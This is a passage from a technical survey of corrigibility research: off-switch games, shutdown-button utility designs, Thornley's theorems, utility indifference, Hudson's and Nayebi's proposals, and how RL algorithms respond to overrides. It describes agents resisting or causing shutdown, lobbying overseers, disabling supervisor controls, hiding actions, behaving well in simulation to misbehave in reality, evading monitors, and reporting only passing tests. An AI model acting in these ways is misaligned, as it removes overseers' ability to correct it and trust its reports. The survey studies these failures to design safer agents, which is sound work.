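At an error rate of 2%, deferring lowers Rob's expected utility from 40 to 39.7, so a slight additional reason to comply would be enough to make Rob defer. But Neth is disputing the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, and a single irreversible mistake could be catastrophic. Whether Rob defers also depends on its initial beliefs about Alice, which may be as hard to specify correctly as the reward function they were supposed to replace. However, *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions.

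In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make the robot's learning about the human part of the game. The human reports preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function, then acts, defers or does nothing. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, a robot with no uncertainty about her utility never defers. Deference therefore requires uncertainty, but the robot must also expect her decision to be better than its own. If messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty does not defer even to a perfectly rational human.

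Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. Robots that used only their best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it roughly. The researchers interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is too strong for many real agents, since a coding agent that deploys without asking but stops when its operator tells it to has not resisted.

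Some apparent human errors may come from how researchers ask for preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers show that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare can look irrational, because they may answer differently each time. A robot that treated these answers as errors would have less reason to defer, so the researchers recommend letting people leave such options unranked.

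### Learning from a partial restriction

The human in the off-switch game can only allow or stop a single action. A partial restriction leaves other actions available, so the agent also has to work out what the restriction implies about them.

Suppose the coding agent can deploy, with the same utilities as before, or hand the fix to a colleague, which has utility 1. It would choose to deploy, but the operator forbids it. If she forbids 90% of bad deployments and 10% of good ones, the probability that this deployment is bad rises from 0.4 to

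(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86

The expected utility of deploying falls from 2 to about −7. The agent now prefers to hand over the fix, even if it could still deploy through the shell. But if the operator withdrew the tool from randomly chosen agents, the probability would stay at 0.4. Deploying would still be worth 2, and the agent would lose 1 by complying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly distinguish between a robot being switched off by a person and by lightning.

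The more confident the agent was before the ban, the more informative the ban must be to justify handing over. The agent does better to hand over once the probability of a bad deployment exceeds 0.45. If it was 60% sure that its deployment was good, the operator need only be about 1.2 times as likely to forbid a bad deployment as a good one. If it was 95% sure, she would have to be nearly 16 times as likely.

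Knowing the reason for a restriction helps an agent work out which other actions it covers, which the agent would otherwise have to guess. If an operator forbids the agent to release a fix with the deployment tool and explains that the payment provider is offline tonight, the agent can infer that releasing it through the shell would be just as bad, but that releasing it tomorrow may be fine.

A reason also lets the agent check whether the operator knows what the agent knows. Suppose the operator forbids a deployment because the tests failed, but the agent has since fixed the problem and the tests now pass. The ban is then only weak evidence that deploying would be bad, and the agent should report the new result. An agent could therefore be less willing to accept a restriction when given a mistaken reason than when given none. Experiments could test this by varying the reason given for a shutdown.

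Some restrictions express what the operator wants rather than a judgement she could get wrong. If she simply doesn't want any releases today, that preference is part of the utility the agent is trying to maximise. The agent would be wrong to dismiss the ban as arbitrary just because it cannot find a technical reason for it.

An agent can learn more from an override than from a ban. The overseer in Tong's model can replace the proposed action with the one she thinks best, and her corrections are the main way the agent learns what she values. An operator who redirects a release from the live servers to a test server shows that she wants to test the release, not abandon it. The agent can learn this only if it knows that she made the change, and it doesn't always know.

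### Confidence, trust and acceptance

If an agent defers because the overseer may know better, it should accept restrictions less readily as it becomes more confident in its plan or trusts the overseer's judgement less. It should also be more willing to accept a limit from someone who has seen evidence it lacks than from someone who applies the same limit to every case. A restriction based on such evidence also lowers the agent's estimate of what it is losing, so it may accept losing a tool it considered valuable a moment earlier.

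Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful to the human, so designers cannot solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. The loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that this approach will be harder to use with general-purpose agents.

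It is unclear how far the prediction applies to language models. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind most of them, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Some indirect evidence suggests that expressed confidence affects their behaviour. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a confident or doubtful phrase into a model's reasoning, then let the model answer a problem itself or delegate it to a tool. In all 18 experiments with open-weight models, the models delegated more often after a doubtful phrase than after a confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But whether the phrase changed a model's decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether the model could solve that problem unaided. Delegating to a tool is different from deferring to a person, but if confidence affects both in the same way, an agent's willingness to accept a restriction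 could depend more on a phrase in its reasoning than on whether its plan is good.

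## Corrigibility: designing agents that let themselves be restricted

An agent that defers because a person may know better has no reason to defer once it is confident that the person doesn't. Designers have therefore looked for ways to make agents accept correction even when they are confident and their goals are wrong. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve its programmers' ability to correct it and any agents it builds.

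They study this property through a simpler problem, an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
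5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third condition matters because an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach its shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

### Why ordinary goals fail the conditions

An agent usually achieves its current goal better if it keeps that goal. This is true even if it learns that its designers meant to give it a different one, because it uses its current goal to judge whether to switch.

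Designers could reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the coding agent expects a utility of 10 from finishing its task and c from shutting down when told to, and there is an even chance that the operator will press the button. The agent can interfere to lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but interfering reduces the value of finishing the task to 9. Its choices are worth

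Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c

Prevent the pressing: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c

Cause the pressing: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c

The agent tries to prevent the button press if the reward c is below 7.75 and to cause it if c is above 10.25. The less the agent loses by interfering, the narrower the range in which it leaves the button alone. If it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 works. A fixed reward can also stop working when the agent's prospects change. If c is 10 and the agent discovers that finishing the task is worth 14, it will try to prevent the press, because doing so is worth 12.7 and leaving the button alone is worth 12.

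Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking its shutdown button wouldn't remove its incentive to mislead them. The agent would look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

### Deriving interference from six premises

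These results concern agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. His agent can also leave the button alone, try to stop it being pressed or try to get it pressed, and each action changes only the probability of a press. His First Theorem has six premises.

An agent that uses *backward induction* predicts its own later choices to work out where each present action leads. Each action then carries some chance of one prospect in which the button is pressed and some chance of another in which it is not.

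*Indifference to attempted button manipulation* means that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what happens afterwards. It therefore values continuing to run after trying to keep the button from being pressed just as much as continuing to run after leaving the button alone.

*Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries* means that moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent. We can therefore treat all the unpressed prospects as a single prospect, U, and all the pressed prospects as another, P.

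*Monotonicity* means that the agent prefers a higher chance of a better prospect. For example, if it prefers U to P, it prefers a 90% chance of U to a 50% chance.

*Transitivity* lets us chain these comparisons together, and *menu-independence* ensures that a comparison between two actions still holds when the third is available.

An agent that prefers U to P will therefore reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers P to U will reliably try to get it pressed. Only an agent with no preference between the two is exempt. But Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. His Third Theorem adds that patient agents will accept losses now to influence whether the button is pressed later, with more patient agents accepting larger losses.

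Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a design. To be sure that an agent won't interfere, designers have to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, he found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and that would clearly help if violated.

### The limits of a single reward

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) attributes the problem to combining everything the agent should care about into one reward. His result concerns environments with three features. First, shutting down gives the agent zero reward from then on. Second, tampering with the reward replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest reward the agent could otherwise earn. Third, some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

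Suppose the agent can earn at most 1 per step from its task, or 2.5 per step after tampering, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its total discounted reward is at most 10 for doing its task, 22.5 for tampering, with rewards starting at the next step, and 0 for shutting down. Even in a catastrophe, the agent earns more by staying on. Nayebi proved that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment of this kind.

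Much of the failure follows from the theorem's assumptions that shutdown earns no reward and catastrophes earn a positive one, so the theorem doesn't imply that every agent with a single reward will resist shutdown. But designers who can't rule out errors in the reward or tampering with it can't rely on maximising that reward to make an agent corrigible.

### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad objects that nobody has asked the agent in Thornley's theorem to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop.

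Part of the explanation is that a request changes the agent's beliefs, as it does in the off-switch game. If the agent concludes from the request that continuing to run could cause a disaster, the theorem's premises still hold, but they now favour shutdown.

A request to shut down also changes the outcomes that the agent compares. Continuing to run would now mean ignoring a person's request, and an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences may rank this below shutting down. Such an agent violates the premise that it doesn't care about attempts at manipulation.

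The reply assumes that the agent is neither badly confused about what people want nor largely unconcerned about it. Thorstad argues that anyone who rejects this assumption has to defend doing so, since an imperfectly aligned agent need not be willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. But corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the agent's goal is wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and is finding out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would resist being turned off, because its programmers' alarm gives it no reason to doubt its goal.

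The reply also deals mainly with requests people have already made. An agent that respected people's preferences might not try to stop them from making a request, but that would be because of its respect, not the request itself. Thorstad's argument shows that competence alone doesn't make an agent resist shutdown, but it doesn't provide a safeguard when an agent lacks the right concerns.

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

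In Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of misbehaviour. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator, so Armstrong asks what would happen if it were indifferent. Soares and colleagues apply a version of his idea to the shutdown button:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if someone presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

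Here U_N is the agent's normal utility, U_S is a utility function that rewards shutdown, and a is what the agent does before it learns whether someone has pressed the button. The correction f(a) makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the button. If the coding agent expects 10 from continuing to run and 3 from shutting down, the correction is 7. If the expected utility of continuing rises to 14, the correction rises to 11, which avoids the problem with a fixed reward.

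Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up anything to change the probability of a press. But until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts as though nobody will. If it writes software to control construction machinery, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey shutdown commands, so it fails the fourth condition.

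The agent also has an incentive to manage the news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But before the toss, it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10. The correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm and fails the third condition. By the same reasoning, it would remove a mechanism that shuts it down after good news, which would violate the second condition.

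Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, develops a version and proves that it meets all five conditions. Designers can add it as a safety layer to any agent that maximises utility, and it gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", since in a hostile one something else might be strong enough to break the layer. Holtman also points to a case from his later work in which an agent meets every condition but is still less corrigible than people would like.

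### Removing preferences about how long to run

Thornley proposes another design, in which the agent cannot compare some pairs of outcomes. The agent has preferences between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is how long the agent runs before it shuts down.

Lacking a preference in this sense differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer run if it became even slightly better. Under this proposal, no improvement to the longer run makes the agent prefer it. The agent chooses a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

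To train such an agent, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, placed it in the same small gridworld many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. The agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at the chosen length, and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and two lengths are available, repeating the first round's length in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent can't remember which length it chose before, it does best by choosing at random.

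Thornley had already reported success with simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. The agents collected an average of about 75% of the value available at the episode length they chose, which was 11% or 18% more than agents trained on ordinary rewards, depending on the algorithm. Their neutrality, a measure of how randomly they chose between lengths, was 0.75 or 0.77. A language model that chose between written options scored the maximum for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

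A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* let language models pay to influence when shutdown occurred, which is closer to resistance. Training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1% afterwards. The training clearly carried over to a new situation. But models that fully satisfied the theory would never pay to influence shutdown, so a probability of 0.30 is still far from the design's goal.

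### What a neutral agent gives up

One of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds shuts the agent down after two steps. In that time, the agent can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An agent that maximises coins always presses the button and collects 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 3 on average. The table shows what happens as the second coin becomes more valuable.

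| Value of the second coin | Always presses | Neutral agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 501 | 499 |

Both agents get the maximum score for usefulness, because the score compares an agent only with the best it could do at its chosen length. Thorstad argues that this hides a loss that can grow without limit. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

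Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins an agent expects to collect is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They avoid this measure because a high score would require the agent to prefer longer runs, and an agent with that preference is liable to resist shutdown.

Their broader answer is that agents in the real world won't choose a length directly. Almost any action leaves some chance of shutdown at every later time. Under some further conditions, an agent trained in this way will then choose the action X with the highest

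Σ u(X | l)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run has that length. The agent acts as though it can't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment, but it can still plan for the long term.

For example, suppose a quick patch is worth 1 however long the coding agent runs, while a careful rewrite is worth 3 if the agent runs long enough to finish it and 0 otherwise. With one short and one long run possible, the patch scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the rewrite scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent starts the rewrite. Suppose it could then raise the chance of a long run from 10% to 90% by resisting shutdown, but resisting would reduce the value of either run by 0.5. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would resist, since this raises the expected value from 0.3 to 2.2. The neutral agent would allow shutdown, since allowing it scores 3 and resisting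 scores −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.

This answers the worry that neutral agents will neglect long projects, but they still won't give anything up to run for longer, even when that would be valuable. The loss Thorstad identifies arises because neutral agents lack the incentive that makes other agents resist shutdown. It should be small where an operator can extend a useful run, and larger where the agent has to protect its own running time.

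Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that an agent that ignores the probability of shutdown treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were guaranteed. Suppose the coding agent has received a command that fails one time in a thousand. Tidying its files is worth 1 if the command works and 0 if it fails, while continuing the rewrite is worth 0 if the command works and 3 if it fails. If the agent gives both outcomes equal weight, it continues the rewrite, so it fails to cooperate with the shutdown even though it may not be trying to survive.

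### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi gives the agent five objectives to avoid the problems of a single reward. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions that greatly change what it could achieve on other goals, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that gains on lower objectives can't make up for a failure to defer.

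Suppose the weights are 150, 70, 60, 50 and 1. Waiting for a person's approval scores +1 on deference and acting without it scores −1, so acting alone loses 300. If the task's utility lies between −10 and 10, the agent could gain at most 70 + 120 + 50 + 20 = 260 on the other four objectives combined, so it always waits.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that AI safety requires non-Archimedean utilities, which allow some considerations to outweigh any amount of others. They treat shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the robot tries to serve a person's preferences. They require that blocking a requested shutdown is never the robot's best choice.

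Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, his agent always waits, leaves the off switch working and sends only true messages. This holds whatever each side knows, so the agent defers even in cases like the file-deletion example, where an agent that only maximised utility would act alone. If the agent learns its objectives imperfectly or plans badly, the bound on its probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

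Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still harm people on average, and that an agent can benefit people on average without being corrigible. He therefore borrows conditions from *Human Control*: the overseer must stop the agent whenever stopping is better, and immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average. An overseer who approves everything doesn't meet the first condition.

The truthfulness objective also leaves a gap, because it requires only that each message be true. A coding agent could report every test that passed and leave out those that failed. It would still wait for the operator's approval, but she would decide without knowing about the failures. Nayebi acknowledges that his design does not solve the problem of learning the objectives accurately. If someone can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible,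 although checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

Hudson starts with an agent crossing a gridworld to reach a target. On the way, it must pass a square that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere prevents such requests. By default, the agent heads straight for the target and refuses any request. If the designers ban refusals, it makes a detour to the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back to the square to trigger more of them.

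His transformation first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to make a detour to prevent them. It then rewards each action with the long-term value the agent would expect under its original goal if it refused all requests, even if it accepts them. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour reduces this to 9, and the square triggers a request half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent's choices are worth

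| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go straight there and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

The agent heads straight for the target and shuts down if asked. Under the new goal, it considers only the reward for its present action, which it receives before it acts, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. It can still pursue long projects because each reward includes a prediction of the action's long-term value.

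Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal that doesn't include preserving itself corrigible. He also proves that performance is no worse up to the first request, under a further condition ensuring that the same actions have the same results. In his experiments in simple gridworlds, agents given standard training resisted, while agents trained on the transformed goals did not. With language models, he applied the transformation only through the prompt, which greatly reduced how often they obscured their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

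The design gives the agent no reason to avoid an action that prevents requests if the action doesn't reduce its reward. Hudson therefore recommends building the request system so that disrupting it always reduces the agent's reward at least slightly. The basic design also doesn't ensure that new agents will be corrigible, so he adds an extension to address this. The reward also depends on an accurate prediction of what would happen if the agent refused, which may be hard to check if the agent never refuses.

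### Making corrigibility the whole goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that a model's only overriding goal should be to help its principal, the person or people in charge of it, to guide, correct and control it. The other designs add corrigibility to a goal that would otherwise work against it. A model with this single goal would protect itself only so that its principal could keep using it, and would stop protecting itself if told to shut down. If asked to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask over what period and which methods were acceptable.

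This goal covers behaviour that the other designs leave out. An agent with this goal would want to fix or report its own broken off switch, because its principal would otherwise have less control, whereas an indifferent agent would have no such reason to act.

The goal also requires obedience that many people would find troubling. Potham and Harms count it as a failure of corrigibility if an agent told to throw away all the food in the pantry gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, or if an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. They therefore recommend oversight of principals and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Those limits would have to come from outside the agent, since an agent that also cared about avoiding harm would no longer have only one goal.

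Potham and Harms set out a programme for training and testing corrigible models but report no results. The main difficulty will probably be defining what counts as control. For example, a person who approves whatever the agent recommends has formal control, even if the agent has shaped every decision.

### When the agent loses a tool and carries on

Most of this work concerns shutdown, after which the agent can't act. An agent that only loses a tool keeps running and may have many chances to get the tool back or replace it.

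In Holtman's main example, an agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the people decide that the factory should stop building petrol cars and press a button that changes the reward for each one to −2. The agent switches to electric cars as soon as they press it. Before then, however, it diverts some production into lobbying them to delay the decision. In simulations where its lobbying was powerful enough, the people never pressed the button during the factory's 25-step life.

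The right amount of compensation removes this incentive. Holtman's agent stopped lobbying when the reward for an electric car after the button press was 2 instead of 1. At 1.5 it still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Utility indifference calculates the right amount automatically, so it can apply to partial restrictions as well as shutdown.

For a withdrawn tool, the compensation must also last exactly as long as the restriction. Before its final tests, the coding agent's options were worth 8.2 with the deploy tool and 4 without it, so compensation of 4.2 makes losing the tool no worse than keeping it. But if the agent still receives the compensation after getting the tool back, its options are worth 12.4, which gives it a strong reason to get the tool back.

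An agent that acts as though no restriction will come also prepares badly for one. The coding agent wouldn't write handover notes that it would need only after losing its deploy tool. This may matter little if the agent shuts down and someone else takes over the project, but an agent that keeps working has to do so unprepared. Hudson's transformation has the same weakness, because it rewards actions as though the agent will refuse every request.

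Neutrality about trajectory lengths doesn't stop an agent from making sacrifices to keep a tool, because losing the tool needn't change when the agent shuts down. Designers might extend the idea by training the agent to have no preference about when it loses a tool, but they would have to decide in advance which losses to cover.

With Hudson's design, the result depends on how the operator imposes the restriction. If she changes the agent's goal so that it no longer values deploying today, the agent accepts the change and has no reason to look for another route. If she only removes the tool, its old goal still gives it a reason to release the fix through the shell. Nayebi's agent would propose using the shell and wait for approval, if its deference covers every route to deployment. An agent whose only goal was to keep its principal in control would have the best reason to ask what removing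 the tool was meant to prevent.

### Whether an agent could endorse being corrigible

An agent might also accept correction because its own reasoning supports doing so. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but nobody knew how to formalise this.

Suppose an agent is confident that a correction is mistaken, but knows that an agent with faulty goals would be just as confident. Suppose also that the agent is wrong in 10% of such disputes, where resisting causes 50 units of harm, and right in the other 90%, where accepting the correction causes 2 units. Always resisting would then cause an average of 5 units of harm per dispute, compared with 1.8 for always accepting. The agent could therefore endorse a policy of accepting corrections in these disputes, even though it expects most of them to be wrong.

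This calculation measures harm by people's standards. The agent that drugs people to satisfy them would count the result as a success, so the argument would give it no reason to accept correction. An agent can endorse corrigibility in this way only if it already gives some weight to what people would consider harmful, or to the possibility that its own standards are wrong. That requires some good values, but far fewer than the agent would need to act well without supervision.

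An agent can have the right values without being corrigible. Its values would give it a reason to accept most corrections, because people can't easily tell it apart from a confident agent with the wrong values. But if accepting a mistaken correction did harm of 10 instead of 2, the average harm from always accepting would be 9, and the same calculation would favour resistance. A corrigible agent would still accept the correction. In the pantry example, an agent that saves the food may have better values than its principal, but it isn't corrigible because it doesn't let the principal decide.

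Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself. An agent that mostly wanted its principal to stay in control would want to correct its remaining faults, since these could weaken that control. This hypothesis is untested, and it depends on the agent recognising its faults. If the agent were mistaken about who its principal was, becoming more corrigible would make it more obedient to the wrong person.

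## How learning algorithms respond when their actions are overridden

Two agents with the same reward can respond differently to the same override because they learn from it differently. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot's learning algorithm includes these interventions in its estimates, a trip outside is worth at most 0.5 and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers gave the outdoor job a higher reward because it mattered more. If the algorithm excludes them, the robot keeps going out.

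### The modified-action Markov decision process

Langlois and Everitt call their model of overrides a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary kind, a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy itself gives to a. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in one situation before letting it act in another. It can also represent a damaged motor that carries out the wrong movement.

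In an ordinary Markov decision process, several common learning objectives lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that they can lead to different policies once something modifies the agent's actions.

### A shortcut that a supervisor blocks half the time

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a yard. Walking to a shortcut costs it 1. Once there, it earns 10 for taking the shortcut or 4 for going round, and either one ends the trip. Half the times it tries to take the shortcut, a supervisor overrides it and sends it round. The robot can prevent this by first spending a step, which costs another 1, on disabling the supervisor's control. Without discounting, the two plans earn on average

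Walk straight there: −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6

Disable the control first: −1 − 1 + 10 = 8

Disabling the control earns more, but whether the robot learns to do it depends on its update rule. Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa each keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after executing action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the executed action towards a target:

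Q-learning: R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Virtual Sarsa: R + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy

Empirical Sarsa: R + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent executes next

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in this example.

Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa all learn that taking the shortcut is worth 10. Overrides don't change that estimate, because when the supervisor sends the robot round, the algorithms update the estimate for going round instead. They differ in how they value the previous step, walking to the shortcut. If the supervisor then sends the robot round, Q-learning's target for that step is still −1 + 10 = 9. Virtual Sarsa's target is also 9, apart from occasional random exploration, because the robot's own policy would have taken the shortcut. Empirical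 Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, so its target is −1 + 4 = 3. On trips without an override its target is 9, so its estimate settles around 6.

A fourth method, evolution strategies, tries many variants of a policy instead of keeping a table, and favours those that earn the most reward over whole episodes.

| Algorithm | Walk straight there | Disable first | Learns to disable? |
|---|---|---|---|
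| Q-learning | 9 | 8 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | 9 | 8 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | 6 | 8 | Yes |

If the supervisor blocks a fraction p of attempts to take the shortcut, Empirical Sarsa values the shortcut at 9 − 6p, so it learns to disable the control when p is above one sixth. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa never learn to disable it, even if the supervisor blocks every attempt after the robot has learned what the shortcut is worth. They earn less reward as a result, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal for the agent.

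The last two algorithms treat an override of the current action differently. Suppose the robot can't disable the control but can hide its use of the shortcut from the supervisor, which lowers the reward from 10 to 8. Taking the shortcut openly earns 7 on average, so evolution strategies learn to hide it. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it still values the open shortcut at 10 and tries to take it.

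Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent, whatever rule the supervisor follows. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict supervisor could prevent. Hudson's corrigibility transformation is meant to achieve a similar result by changing the reward instead of the update rule.

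Empirical Sarsa may have no stable policy to converge to. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the supervisor intervenes only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. As long as the agent sometimes chooses something else, this action is worth more than any other. Once the agent always chooses it, the override lowers its value to −0.8, which is less than the 2 that another action is worth.

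### Testing the algorithms

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in an environment where an agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and gets the one it didn't choose 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

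Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
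| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and completed it honestly would earn an average reward of 1.8. Agents trained with evolution strategies earned more by behaving well in simulation to get permission to misbehave in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, because their failures make the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor. But these agents didn't learn from the overrides that they were doing anything wrong. An agent that defers because a person may know better would have treated the overrides as evidence that it was making a mistake.

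They also used modified versions of two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the first, the agent's direct path to a goal crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption freezes it for the rest of the episode. Pressing a button off that path disables the interruption. In the original version, the direct route earns 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, and the detour to the button earns 38, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). A frozen agent loses 1 per step until the episode ends after 100 steps, so the direct route averages about −29. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa nevertheless learned not to press the button, although some Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated, probably because training was unstable. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press it.

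In the second environment, the agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and did worse than the other two algorithms, which avoided it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to the agent's control over its own actions. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment, because Q-learning does take the environment into account.

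### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had studied a narrower version of the problem, in which an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with a fixed one, such as stopping or stepping away from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, and so neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

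More precisely, the agent's own policy must eventually do as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task, even as the probability that an interruption takes effect rises to 1. This probability has to rise slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. For example, it can be 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1.

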